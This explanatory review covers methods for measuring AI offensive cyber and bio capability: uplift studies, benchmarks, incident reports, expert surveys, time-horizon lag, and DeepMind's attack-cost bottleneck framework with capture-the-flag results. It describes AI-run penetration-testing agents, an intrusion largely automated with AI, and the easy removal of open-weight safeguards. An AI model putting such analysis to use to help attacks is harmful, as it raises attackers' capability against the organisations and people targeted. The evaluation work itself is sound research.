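# How the offensive capabilities of fast-changing AI are studied: literature review, hands-on testing, incident analysis and expert judgement

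## Dual-use AI, offensive capability and four ways to study it

A dual-use technology serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, often through the same function. Artificial intelligence (AI) is an unusually broad case. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) calls AI dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", since some tasks that require intelligence are benign and others are not. One of its examples is software that examines other software for vulnerabilities, or security flaws. A company can run such a program to find and repair flaws in its own products, but a criminal can run it to find the same flaws and then write an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of a flaw. Inspecting the program does not reveal how it will be used.

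Offensive capability is an AI system's ability, alone or with a user, to contribute to an attack or other deliberate harm. Researchers have studied it mostly in cybersecurity and biology, where a lack of expertise has held back many would-be attackers.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines capability as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". For a language model, those conditions include the harness, which is the software (tools, memory, instructions and a control loop) that turns the model into a working agent. They also include elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the system's best performance. The report notes that, for some models, outside teams have reportedly built harnesses that drew out greater cyber capabilities than pre-release tests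 had found. A low score may therefore mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the testers did not bring out its best performance.

### Four questions that look like one

A headline such as "AI can help hackers" might be based on an answer to any of four questions: what the model can do in a test, what it adds to the means a user already has, whether attackers use it, and how much harm results. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to another, but evidence for one is usually weak evidence for the others.

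Test performance is the easiest to establish. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The result is striking, but it does not show whether a person using o3 would get further in a real laboratory than the same person with a search engine and a textbook.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. It can be small even when a model's test scores are high, if the information was already easy to find or if the hard part is manual skill rather than knowledge. Early uplift studies in biology found little or no effect, generally without statistical significance, but their samples were small and their participants may not have been representative. A later study of models without the relevant safeguards found substantial uplift over internet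 access alone. A related idea in policy debates about releasing a model is marginal risk, the risk the release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

Test scores cannot show whether attackers actually use a system, because that depends on what people choose to do. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with humans stepping in only at critical decision points. The report is direct evidence of use but poor evidence of uplift, because there was no comparison with the same attacker working without the models.

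Harm is the hardest of the four. Several kinds of cyberattack increased between 2024 and 2025, and Bengio and colleagues tried to judge how far AI had contributed to each increase. They thought its contribution to the rise in data and credential theft was limited and probably secondary to other factors. The counts are also hard to interpret, since a rise in recorded attacks may reflect more attacks or better detection.

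Results on one test do not always carry over to another, let alone to the real world. One AI system placed in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level hacking competition, but solved none of the challenges in PlaidCTF, a professional one.

### What each method observes and what it infers

In a literature review, the first of four common methods, researchers collect the published studies on a question and weigh them against each other. They directly observe only what other people chose to publish about what they did and found. They have to infer that the findings still hold for newer systems and that unpublished work would not change the conclusions. The great advantage is breadth. Someone who read only one of the biology uplift studies would come away with a confident answer, which they would not have after reading several.

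Hands-on testing means giving set tasks to an AI system, or to people using it, under controlled conditions and scoring the results. Often the tasks form a benchmark, a fixed set with a scoring rule that allows comparison between systems. In cybersecurity they may instead form a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an attacker must complete many linked steps. Only this method lets researchers observe performance directly, but they must still infer what would happen outside the test. A benchmark overstates capability if its questions were in the model's training data, and understates it if elicitation was poor. Benchmarks also reach saturation, when the best systems all score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. In biology, legal limits and safety risks keep testers from using the real task, so they often substitute a harmless one that resembles it, such as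 culturing low-risk bacteria, and then have to argue that the resemblance is close enough.

Incident analysis draws conclusions about capability and use from recorded real-world misuse. It is the only one of the four methods that starts with actual attackers. But analysts see only the cases that somebody detected, connected with AI and decided to disclose, and they must infer everything about the rest. The known cases also underrepresent attackers who run models on private computers, whose activity leaves no trace with any AI company. Bengio and colleagues add that incident and threat reports rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

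Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting experts' estimates. In a Delphi study, the organisers repeat it in rounds, showing participants feedback on the group's answers so that they can revise their own. Elicitation records what experts believe, and using those beliefs as evidence about the world assumes they are accurate, which depends on whether the experts have had any chance to learn from being wrong. They have mostly had no such chance with events that have never happened, such as an epidemic started with AI help. Yet decision-makers most want numerical estimates for those events, and testing and incident records cannot provide them on their own.

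Because each method is prone to different errors, researchers often try to triangulate by using several methods to answer the same question. This works only to the extent that the errors do differ. For example, an expert panel adds less than it seems to if its members have all read the same benchmark paper.

### Publicly available systems, publicly available evidence

Most researchers have to work with what is publicly available, and the phrase has two senses.

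Applied to systems, the term means that anyone can use them. Some are hosted services, where the model stays on the provider's computers and users send it requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. Others are open-weight models, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. The provider of a hosted service can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. Once weights are released, nobody can recall them or monitor how they are used on private machines, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Open-weight models do make research easier to repeat, because a second team can test exactly the same model as the first, whereas a provider may alter or retire a hosted one. Testers still have to decide which version of an open-weight model matters, since a harmful request that the released version refuses may be answered by a copy an attacker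 has modified.

Evidence is "publicly available" if anyone can read it, as with scientific papers, company reports, public records of software vulnerabilities and news stories. This excludes classified information and anything that requires privileged access, which a developer's own staff have and outside testers sometimes get by agreement. Much is not public. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, governments often classify what they know about other states' use of AI, and developers sometimes withhold the results of biological and chemical tests as too sensitive to publish. Public access to a model and public evidence about it do not always go together. A model that anyone can download may have test results that only its developer has seen, and a company can publish a long report about a model that outsiders cannot run.

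The public record of offensive AI use was thin in the field's early days. When Brundage and colleagues published their report in February 2018, after a workshop in Oxford the year before, the publicly disclosed uses they could find were experiments by "white hat" researchers, who look for weaknesses in order to get them fixed. In one experiment, a team at the security company ZeroFox showed that a fully automated system could write posts tailored to a Twitter user's interests and get a high rate of clicks on a link that could have been malicious. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attacks by real adversaries using AI, although 62% of respondents in a survey at the Black Hat security conference expected such attacks within twelve months. The report did not treat this as proof that there had been no attacks. A successful phishing campaign looks much the same to its victims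 whether AI, simple automation or human labour produced it, so attacks using AI could have gone unrecognised. By 2026 the record was much fuller, with AI companies reporting that criminals and groups linked to states were using their models, but attribution was still difficult.

### Study lag

All four methods take time, and the systems change while they are being studied. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation that drew on expert input and technical literature, AI's cyber capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them, and no widely accepted framework exists for evaluating them.

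Study lag is the time between the release of the systems a study examined and the moment someone relies on its result. Testing, writing and review account for part of it. The rest accumulates after publication, for as long as people keep citing the study, so even a study published promptly can have a long lag.

A rough calculation shows how far a study can fall behind the models available to its reader. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. If a quantity doubles every D months, a lag of L months leaves a study behind by a factor of 2^(L/D).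 For a lag of twelve months, the factor is 2^(12/3.6), or about ten. If the models in the study could manage one-hour tasks, the models available to its reader can manage tasks of about ten hours.

The answer depends heavily on the rate of growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019. At that pace, a year's lag means falling behind by a factor of less than four.

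| Study lag | Factor if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Factor if it doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 10 | 3.6 |
| 24 months | about 100 | 13 |

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the twelve-month factor between about 8 and 13. The horizons of individual models were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift those horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

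A time horizon ten times as long also doesn't mean ten times the capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

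Most importantly, the figure comes from software tasks and does not necessarily apply to every kind of harm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result, and cautioned that other work may not have sped up as much. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement, one of which asked models to design new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Performance in everyday use may lag further. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data on work inside two AI companies, at a success rate of 80%, and found the extrapolations 33 times too long for OpenAI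 and 41 times too long for Google. Cyberattack is largely software work, so a factor of ten per year may be a reasonable first guess for some parts of it, but there is no reason to expect a novice's laboratory skill to follow the same curve.

Lag affects the methods differently. Hands-on testers can in principle start on the day a model comes out, but they are short of staff. On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, METR warns that some releases are measured late and others never. Expert judgement is quick to collect but can go out of date just as quickly. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Seven weeks later, the estimate for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours,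 and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already judged the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. How far off they were was uncertain, because the benchmark was close to saturation and the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Literature reviews are the most affected by delay, because they add their own delay to that of every study they cover. Bengio and colleagues published their review in February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025. Anyone who uses it in December 2026 is relying on tests of systems at least a year old, and older where the underlying studies were slow to appear. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged the problem, writing that the early biology uplift studies had "quickly become outdated".

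## Literature reviews joined to expert opinion: three studies, 2021 to 2024

Research papers show what somebody managed to do with AI, often once and in a laboratory. They are a poor guide to which of those results a hospital or bank should worry about, so reviewers have often added expert opinion. Three assessments of offensive AI from 2021 to 2024 combined literature review and expert judgement in different ways, and all three are now old enough to compare with later events.

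### From 225 papers to 32 capabilities

In *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2023) studied which uses of AI most threaten companies, hospitals and government agencies. They released a first version in July 2021 and a heavily revised one in January 2023. The revised manuscript is dated 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the study describes the field shortly before language models changed it. They defined offensive AI broadly, as "the use or abuse of AI to accomplish a malicious task". "Abuse" means attacking someone else's AI, for instance by tampering with the data a company's model learns from.

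The team organised its search around ATT&CK, a public catalogue in which the American nonprofit MITRE divides attacks on organisations into 14 steps, from reconnaissance to the final damage. Five academic groups at different institutions each took the steps closest to their expertise, looked for ways AI had helped or could help an attacker there, and then checked one another's work. They accepted English-language, peer-reviewed papers from 1999 onwards, and also preprints on AI, because leading researchers tend to post their newest work as preprints. The search produced 225 papers, from which the team drew up a list of 32 capabilities (33 in the first version) in seven categories: automation, campaign resilience, credential theft, exploit development, information gathering, social engineering and stealth. Finally, it compared the list with cases from the news and MITRE to see whether anything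 was missing.

The "could help" criterion is broad. The entry on spear phishing, meaning deception tailored to one victim, includes a real 2019 fraud in which criminals used a cloned voice to cheat a chief executive out of $240,000. The entry on coordinated attacks relies partly on a paper about hypothetical malware. Another entry cites a statistical model that predicts how many intrusions an organisation will suffer, on the reasoning that an attacker could train a similar model to pick weak targets. Each entry counts as one capability, so the total of 32 covers plausible uses, some observed and some imagined, and does not measure how well any of them worked.

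### How the experts' answers became a ranking

Mirsky and colleagues surveyed 35 people, 16 from academia and 19 from industry and government, to separate the serious threats from the impractical ones. Each participant had at least two years' experience in both AI and cybersecurity. The team attributed the small sample to how busy such people are. It also seems to have recruited from its own institutions, since six of the seven where the authors worked also appear among the participants' employers.

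The questionnaire had 204 questions, and participants took 30 to 60 minutes over it, which works out at 9 to 18 seconds per question. For each capability they gave four ratings from 1 to 7, which the team rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- profit (P), the attacker's gain from using AI over other methods
- achievability (A), how easily the attacker could get the AI working
- defeatability (D), how easily a defender could detect or prevent the attack
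- harm (H), the physical, psychological or financial damage

Mirsky and colleagues calculated a threat score, T = H × ((P + A) / 2) / D. The average of profit (P) and achievability (A) represents the attacker's motivation. Dividing motivation by defeatability (D) gives what the team called risk, and multiplying risk by harm (H) gives the threat score. The team called a threat significant if T was above 1. Because H cannot exceed 1, T can be above 1 only when motivation is greater than defeatability.

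Suppose the panel gives a capability 0.8 for profit, 0.6 for achievability, 0.5 for defeatability and 0.8 for harm. Motivation is then 0.7 and the score is 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.5, or 1.12, a significant threat. If defeatability is 0.6 instead, the score falls to 0.93 and the threat is no longer significant. That change is a little over half a point on the original seven-point scale, and a rating made in fifteen seconds could easily vary by that much. The formula is reasonable for sorting a long list, but whether a score lands just above or just below 1 means very little.

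The definition of achievability mattered more in the long run. Participants had to consider that the attacker "must implement, train, test, and deploy the AI", and to include the cost. That was fair in 2021. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) traced offensive AI research back to 2008 and found that researchers had built most of the tools from scratch. Once anyone could rent a trained language model, attackers no longer had to do much of that work, so the achievability ratings lost their basis.

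### Academia, industry and thirteen more experts

Academics and industry respondents both ranked impersonation (using AI to fake a person's voice or face) first. They disagreed about biometric spoofing (fooling a fingerprint or face scanner), which academics ranked second and industry left out of its top ten. Mirsky and colleagues suggested that academics knew the research on fooling these scanners, while people in industry knew that few organisations depend on them. Academics also gave higher scores overall. They rated all seven categories as significant threats, while industry did not rate stealth, credential theft or campaign resilience as significant.

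The earlier version, which Mirsky and colleagues titled *SoK*, reports the same questionnaire with only 22 participants, 11 from each profession. Comparing the two versions is one way to check how much of this is a real difference between the professions.

| Rank | Industry, 22-person panel | Industry, 35-person panel | Academia, 22-person panel | Academia, 35-person panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
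| 1 | Reverse engineering | Impersonation | Biometric spoofing | Impersonation |
| 2 | Impersonation | Spear phishing | Impersonation | Biometric spoofing |
| 3 | AI model theft | Phishing campaigns | Spear phishing | Target selection |
| 4 | Spear phishing | Persona building | AI model theft | Spear phishing |
| 5 | Persona building | Vulnerability detection | Mining public information | Mining public information |

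The two professions' top-ten lists had three entries in common under the smaller panel and six under the larger one. In industry's list, reverse engineering (working out how compiled software functions) fell from first to sixth, and AI model theft dropped out. Some of the apparent disagreement between the professions was probably noise from asking only eleven people. Each profession's list kept seven of its ten entries when the panel changed, so the lists are more reliable about which entries belong in the top ten than about their order.

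The earlier version gave a margin of error of about 20%, assuming 100,000 eligible experts. That is roughly right for a percentage from a random sample of 22, but these experts were not randomly sampled, and the revised version omits the calculation. The revision still lists model theft among the top three threats, in text kept from the earlier version, although its chart of the new scores ranks it eighth. A later author who quotes "the ranking by Mirsky and colleagues" could mean either panel's ranking.

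### Four kinds of source, one set of criteria

*SoK: On the Offensive Potential of AI* (Schröer, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2024) draws on a wider range of sources: 95 research papers, 38 briefings from security-industry events such as Black Hat, a survey of 549 people with varied backgrounds, and the opinions of 12 experts. ("SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, a type of review common in security research.) It considers harm to people as well as to computer systems, whereas Mirsky and colleagues looked only at organisations.

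Such different material is hard to compare. A paper reports an experiment, a briefing may demonstrate a tool, and a survey answer may be one sentence about a worry. Schröer and colleagues therefore devised a common set of criteria covering the essential technological factors in an offensive use of AI, and analysed all four sources with it. A reviewer can then notice a use that practitioners demonstrate but academics ignore, or one that frightens the public but that no expert mentions. The criteria describe how a use of AI works, but not how likely or how damaging it is, which the four ratings in the earlier study were meant to measure.

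The papers contribute documented methods and results that other people can examine. According to a machine-written summary of the study, Schröer and colleagues screened 3,311 papers and kept 95, with two reviewers per paper and a procedure for settling disagreements. The briefings add work by practitioners, who often have no reason to write it up for a journal. The experts add judgement about what is missing. Schröer and colleagues gave them a questionnaire, then had them write statements under set instructions. The same summary mentions ten open problems that resulted.

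Some laypeople in the public survey misunderstood the term "offensive AI" and took it to include AI replacing workers, as Schröer, Pajola and colleagues later reported. Such answers are almost useless as evidence of what AI can do in an attack, but they are good evidence of which harms people have in mind. They also show that future public surveys on the subject risk the same misunderstanding.

The wide search found uses that earlier reviews had overlooked. According to the summary, one was attribute inference, in which a model deduces private facts about a person from other data. A review organised around attacks on company networks would have little reason to look for it. Schröer and colleagues mainly described what was already possible, so they made fewer predictions that could be checked. But their account still dated, and by December 2026 it was two years old.

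### The BSI's assumption

In April 2024 the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, published a narrower study, *How is AI changing the cyber threat landscape?* The agency surveyed offensive tools that were already accessible and assumed no significant breakthrough in language models in the near future. It wrote that the limits of the new models were "yet to be explored" and that it was unclear how disruptive they would be. In April 2026 the agency said it expected upheavals in the handling of vulnerabilities.

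These positions do not strictly contradict each other. Two years may lie outside "the near future", and an inventory of existing tools can be accurate when published without indicating what will come next. But the 2024 BSI assessment assumed that there would be no breakthrough, and that assumption became less secure within months, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, call reasoning models "another big step forward", though they also cite contested research arguing that such models are merely better at matching patterns. Anyone relying on the BSI assessment in 2025 would have had to decide whether reasoning models were the breakthrough it had ruled out.

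Mirsky and colleagues made a similar assumption, that attackers would have to build their own AI. They put it inside the definition of a rating, where it is much easier to miss.

### Scoring the early predictions

Happe and Cito reviewed the first two years of research on using language models for penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They also compared the predictions of Mirsky and colleagues with what had happened by mid-2025.

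The predictions did well on the broad categories. Mirsky and colleagues had named social engineering, information gathering and exploit development as the most threatening. Happe and Cito read misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found attackers using language models for all three: to write deceptive messages, to look things up much as they would with a search engine, and to develop and debug malicious software. The attackers were mostly doing familiar work faster, and Happe and Cito found no new methods of attack.

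The two judgements about autonomy proved less accurate. Mirsky and colleagues made both judgements, which the 2025 review quotes. One was that AI technologies were "not mature enough to create agents" able to carry on an attack without human supervision and help. The other was that botnets, or networks of hijacked computers, would probably not deal autonomously in the near future with varied and complex systems such as an organisation's network.

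Happe and Cito date the botnet forecast to 2021. The earlier version does contain it, but Mirsky and colleagues repeated it almost unchanged in the manuscript of November 2022. The introduction to that manuscript also includes the sentence about immature agents, which the earlier introduction lacks. So the team had reconsidered the matter after more than a year and, if anything, become more definite.

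The first contrary evidence came about eight months later, in July 2023, when Happe and colleagues presented a prototype that used a language model to attempt privilege escalation on a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine without human help. Privilege escalation means turning an ordinary user's rights into an administrator's. In *LLMs for Offensive Security*, a set of slides looking back on this period, Happe (2026) judges that the models were typically too weak for complex tasks and could take in very little text at once. In 2024 developers gave models better ways to use outside tools, and researchers gave their prototypes better planning. One team found that a hierarchy of planning and specialist agents improved results sixfold. By February 2025 Happe and colleagues had a prototype working on a realistic company network, which was almost exactly the example Mirsky and colleagues had given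 of what would not happen soon. The prototype's results still varied from one run to the next.

In the real-world intrusion disclosed in November 2025, an attacker automated 80–90% of the effort. This nearly refuted the judgement about agents, but humans still made the critical decisions, so the judgement could still hold if "without human supervision" is read strictly. The case also casts doubt on another forecast, that AI incidents would increase only at the beginning and end of attacks, because automation on that scale almost certainly included the middle.

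The botnet forecast may have been literally correct, since none of these systems was a botnet, but the reasons behind it have held up less well. Mirsky and colleagues argued that AI could not learn new tasks on its own, that attackers lacked data about the networks they would need to train for, and that a large model running inside a victim's network would be easy to notice. But a hosted language model is already trained and runs on its provider's computers.

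Happe and Cito are not neutral graders, because Happe led the work on three of the prototypes they discuss, including the one they identify as the first. But the scoring depends mainly on the prototypes' existence and dates, which are easy to check. Their own review was also soon out of date. They wrote that industry was not yet using systems like the academic prototypes, and the November 2025 case came four months after their paper.

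Vague timing makes these scores less certain than they appear. Mirsky and colleagues gave no probabilities and no deadline firmer than "the next few years". Surveys with a deadline can be just as hard to score if nobody defines the event. Mirsky and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by the research company Forrester in which 49% of 102 organisations expected offensive AI techniques to appear within twelve months. Two years earlier, Brundage and colleagues had cited the Black Hat survey, which had the same horizon and a higher figure. Forecasting studies that collect numerical estimates about defined events avoid some of these problems.

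### What reaches the literature, and when

Some of the lag in a review is ordinary publication delay. The revised version by Mirsky and colleagues came eighteen months after the first. The conference version of *SoK* (2025), by Schröer and colleagues, appeared on 9 April, less than four months after the preprint of 24 December 2024. Reviewers can save months by reading preprints, but many preprints are missing from the databases where a systematic search usually begins. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2026), for example, is a review of the ethics sections in papers on autonomous hacking agents, and it covered 54 papers. A search of Scopus, a large index of published research, found 35 of them. The other 19, about a third of the total, were found only by following citations forward from two early papers.

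Happe and Cito found the academic papers for their review through eleven earlier surveys. This is an efficient way to cover a crowded field, but it adds delay and a second round of selection, because an earlier survey had to include a paper before they could find it.

Successful demonstrations are also more likely to be published, because a team whose agent fails to break into anything has less to report. A literature review's inclusion rules can strengthen this bias. *Recognition Without Mitigation* covers only papers whose main contribution is a working prototype with results from a real run, and excludes benchmarks and capability evaluations. Those rules suit a study of research ethics, but the resulting sample would be a bad one for estimating how often such agents succeed.

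A success in a paper is also weak evidence of reliability unless the author reports the failures. The researcher Sean Heelan did this after using OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Heelan ran the same request 100 times, and the model identified the flaw in 8 runs and missed it in 92. For an attacker who can make 100 attempts and check the answers, finding the flaw at all may matter more than the 92 misses.

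Other omissions make AI look weaker than it is. Attackers rarely publish their methods. Language models specialised for security work are typically kept private, so none of the prototypes Happe and Cito reviewed used one. Publication delay also leads reviews to underestimate AI. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out the bias towards success, because a review can overstate how reliably last year's models worked while underestimating what this year's models can do.

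Expert opinion should add knowledge of unpublished work and failed attempts, but it helps less when the experts have read the same papers as the reviewers. Mirsky and colleagues attribute the academics' second-place ranking of biometric spoofing to recent research on it. Their survey added to the overlap by showing participants examples of each capability just before they rated it. Agreement between the panel and the literature therefore partly reflects the literature's influence on the panel. The industry participants were a more useful check where they disagreed, and the briefings that Schröer and colleagues collected have a similar value. Repeating the questions in Delphi rounds would let experts correct one another's mistakes, but it could not supply evidence that none of them had seen.

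### Why the list outlasted the forecasts

Arguably, the main use of these reviews was always to classify attackers' uses of AI, not to forecast them. Happe and Cito rejected the judgements about autonomy but still used the list from Mirsky and colleagues to sort the new prototypes. Under automation, the prototypes covered adapting attacks, coordinating them, choosing the next machine to attack and choosing an entry point. *Graph of Effort* (2025), a method for judging which vulnerabilities AI makes easier to exploit, also divides attackers' uses of AI into the five tasks Mirsky and colleagues had listed: prediction, generation, analysis, retrieval and decision making.

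The reply is partly convincing. The list has lasted because it follows the steps of an attack, and attackers still have to get in and move around, whatever software they use. But almost any development would fit categories this broad, so new work fitting them is weak evidence that they were well chosen.

In both versions, Mirsky and colleagues distinguished "AI-based tools", which perform one specific task for an attacker, from "AI-driven bots", which carry out one or more steps of an attack without human intervention. They were wrong to expect little from the bots for some years, but the distinction is still useful for classifying the agents of 2025. The threat scores cannot be reused in the same way, because participants rated achievability for an attacker who had to build and train the AI. Updating those ratings would mean asking the experts again.

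## From recorded misuse to test questions: Google DeepMind's cyberattack framework

Whereas Mirsky and colleagues started from published papers, a team at Google DeepMind chose its tests using records of what attackers had tried to do with AI. Experts had a narrower role, estimating what it would cost to repeat past attacks. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) say the purpose was to help defenders decide which protections to build first.

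### From 12,000 records to seven attack chains

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, supplied more than 12,000 records from 20 countries. Flynn and colleagues describe them as attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, while the team's technical paper describes them as instances of AI involvement in cyber incidents. The two descriptions differ slightly, because someone who asks a chatbot to fix a malicious script has tried to use AI but may never have attacked anyone. The number of records is therefore a poor measure of AI-assisted crime. The distinction matters less for choosing test questions, because even a failed attempt shows what attackers want help with.

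The team reduced the records to seven typical attacks:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a service with traffic until it fails
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands to a database through a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks, which use a vulnerability the software's maker does not yet know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page for visitors' browsers to run

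All seven kinds of attack are older than language models, and a security textbook would list much the same ones. The team illustrated them with incidents such as Stuxnet (2010) and WannaCry (2017). The records of AI misuse probably did more to confirm that attackers were using AI for familiar kinds of attack than to reveal new ones.

The team then divided each attack into the seven phases of the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that runs from studying the target to the final theft or damage. An attack chain is one type of attack divided into these phases.

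### Why the dearest stage matters most

Some phases of an attack take months and others an afternoon. The team called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources an attack needed, and focused its tests on the skills those phases require. To see why, suppose an attack costs $100,000 and has four phases, and AI can take over 90% of the work in only one of them.

| Stage (all figures invented) | Cost without AI | AI does 90% of the cheapest stage | AI does 90% of the dearest stage |
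|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Building the tools | $60,000 | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Breaking in | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Staying hidden | $5,000 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $95,500 | $46,000 |

Automating the cheapest stage cuts the total cost of an attack by 4.5%, and automating the most expensive stage cuts it by 54%. An attacker with a million dollars could afford ten attacks without AI, still ten with the cheapest stage automated, and 21 with the most expensive stage automated.

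In general, if stage i accounts for a share sᵢ of the cost and AI removes a fraction aᵢ of that stage's cost, the total saving is the sum of sᵢ × aᵢ over all stages. Improving at one stage therefore cannot save more than that stage's share. Once AI builds the tools, the bottleneck becomes breaking in, which accounts for $25,000 of the remaining $46,000, or 54%, up from 25%.

### Ten experts price thirteen attacks

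The team could not get the shares from the misuse records, because a record of someone asking an AI system for help does not include the cost of the whole attack. It therefore drew up a first list of bottlenecks from files in which Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reconstructs attacks phase by phase. It then tested the list by asking experts to estimate the cost of 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the 2017 data breach at Equifax.

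Ten offensive security experts from Google each assessed two attacks. For every phase of an attack, they estimated the working days and direct expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI tools. They gave ranges and rated their own confidence. Seven attacks were assessed by two experts, who read each other's reasoning and could revise their figures. The other six got one estimate each, on which a second expert commented anonymously. The process resembled a very small Delphi study. The team converted working days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year.

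| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious tools) | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Delivery (getting them to the target) | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation (using a vulnerability to get in) | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Installation (securing a lasting foothold) | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |
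| Command and control (directing the hijacked machines) | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives (stealing, spying or destroying) | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |

Weaponisation was the most common bottleneck, and its average cost equals about five months of one expert's salary. In the last row, nearly all of the $525,000 average comes from one attack, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Without it, the average is $16,500, and the phase drops from the most expensive of the seven to about fifth. Its share of cost changes much less, from 18% to 11%, so the shares are safer to use than the averages. Even so, the shares come from colleagues at one company and cover thirteen attacks, chosen because they were exceptionally harmful.

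A bigger worry is that the cost estimates are based on experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that companies' danger thresholds mostly concern help for attackers with little skill. A Google expert may get through installation in a few days, while a novice may never manage it. AI help with installation could therefore decide whether a novice's attack happens at all, yet a table of expert costs would rank that phase last.

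### Fifty challenges and an early model

The team took 50 capture-the-flag challenges from a private library belonging to the testing company Pattern Labs. In these exercises, the solver has to get past a system's defences to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Some required the solver to find and exploit a vulnerability on a single machine, some required the solver to avoid detection software, and others simulated a network. Experts rated 2 of the challenges trivial, 8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard, partly by comparing them with public exercises.

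The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, using both its own harness and the vendor's. The model had 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 easy, 4 medium and 1 hard.

The team also reported success rates for groups of skills, each of which matters in one or more phases:

| Skill group | Success rate |
|---|---|
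| Operational security (staying hidden) | 40% |
| Malware development | 30% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% |

The success rates of 11.11% and 6.25% are misleadingly precise, because they represent one success in nine and one in sixteen. A single extra success could have doubled either figure. The model often failed through small errors, such as using a command option that doesn't exist, or got stuck trying minor variations of the same idea. The team suggested that the model did better at staying hidden because those challenges depended less on long sequences of error-free commands.

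A lower score could be more worrying than the best one if it applied to a costlier stage of an attack. The team thought skill at staying hidden mattered mainly for installation and command and control, which together made up less than 10% of the average cost. Weaponisation, which includes writing malware, made up 36%. If success rates equalled the fraction of work automated, the 40% score would save an attacker about 4% of the total cost and the 30% score about 11%. But solving three puzzles in ten is a long way from doing three tenths of a professional's work, and the framework has no tested rule for converting one into the other. The conversion depends on judgement and is the weakest step in the design.

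The team concluded that the model lacked the capabilities to give attackers a breakthrough. That was a reasonable conclusion for early 2025, since the model solved 1 of the 12 hard challenges.

### The same test, eight months later

Google kept using the challenges, so their history is unusually easy to follow. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report on its next generation of models, gives results from July. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) followed in November.

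| Model | Easy (of 8) | Medium (of 28) | Hard (of 12) | Attempts per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 4 | 1 | 10–30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 14 | 6 | 100 |
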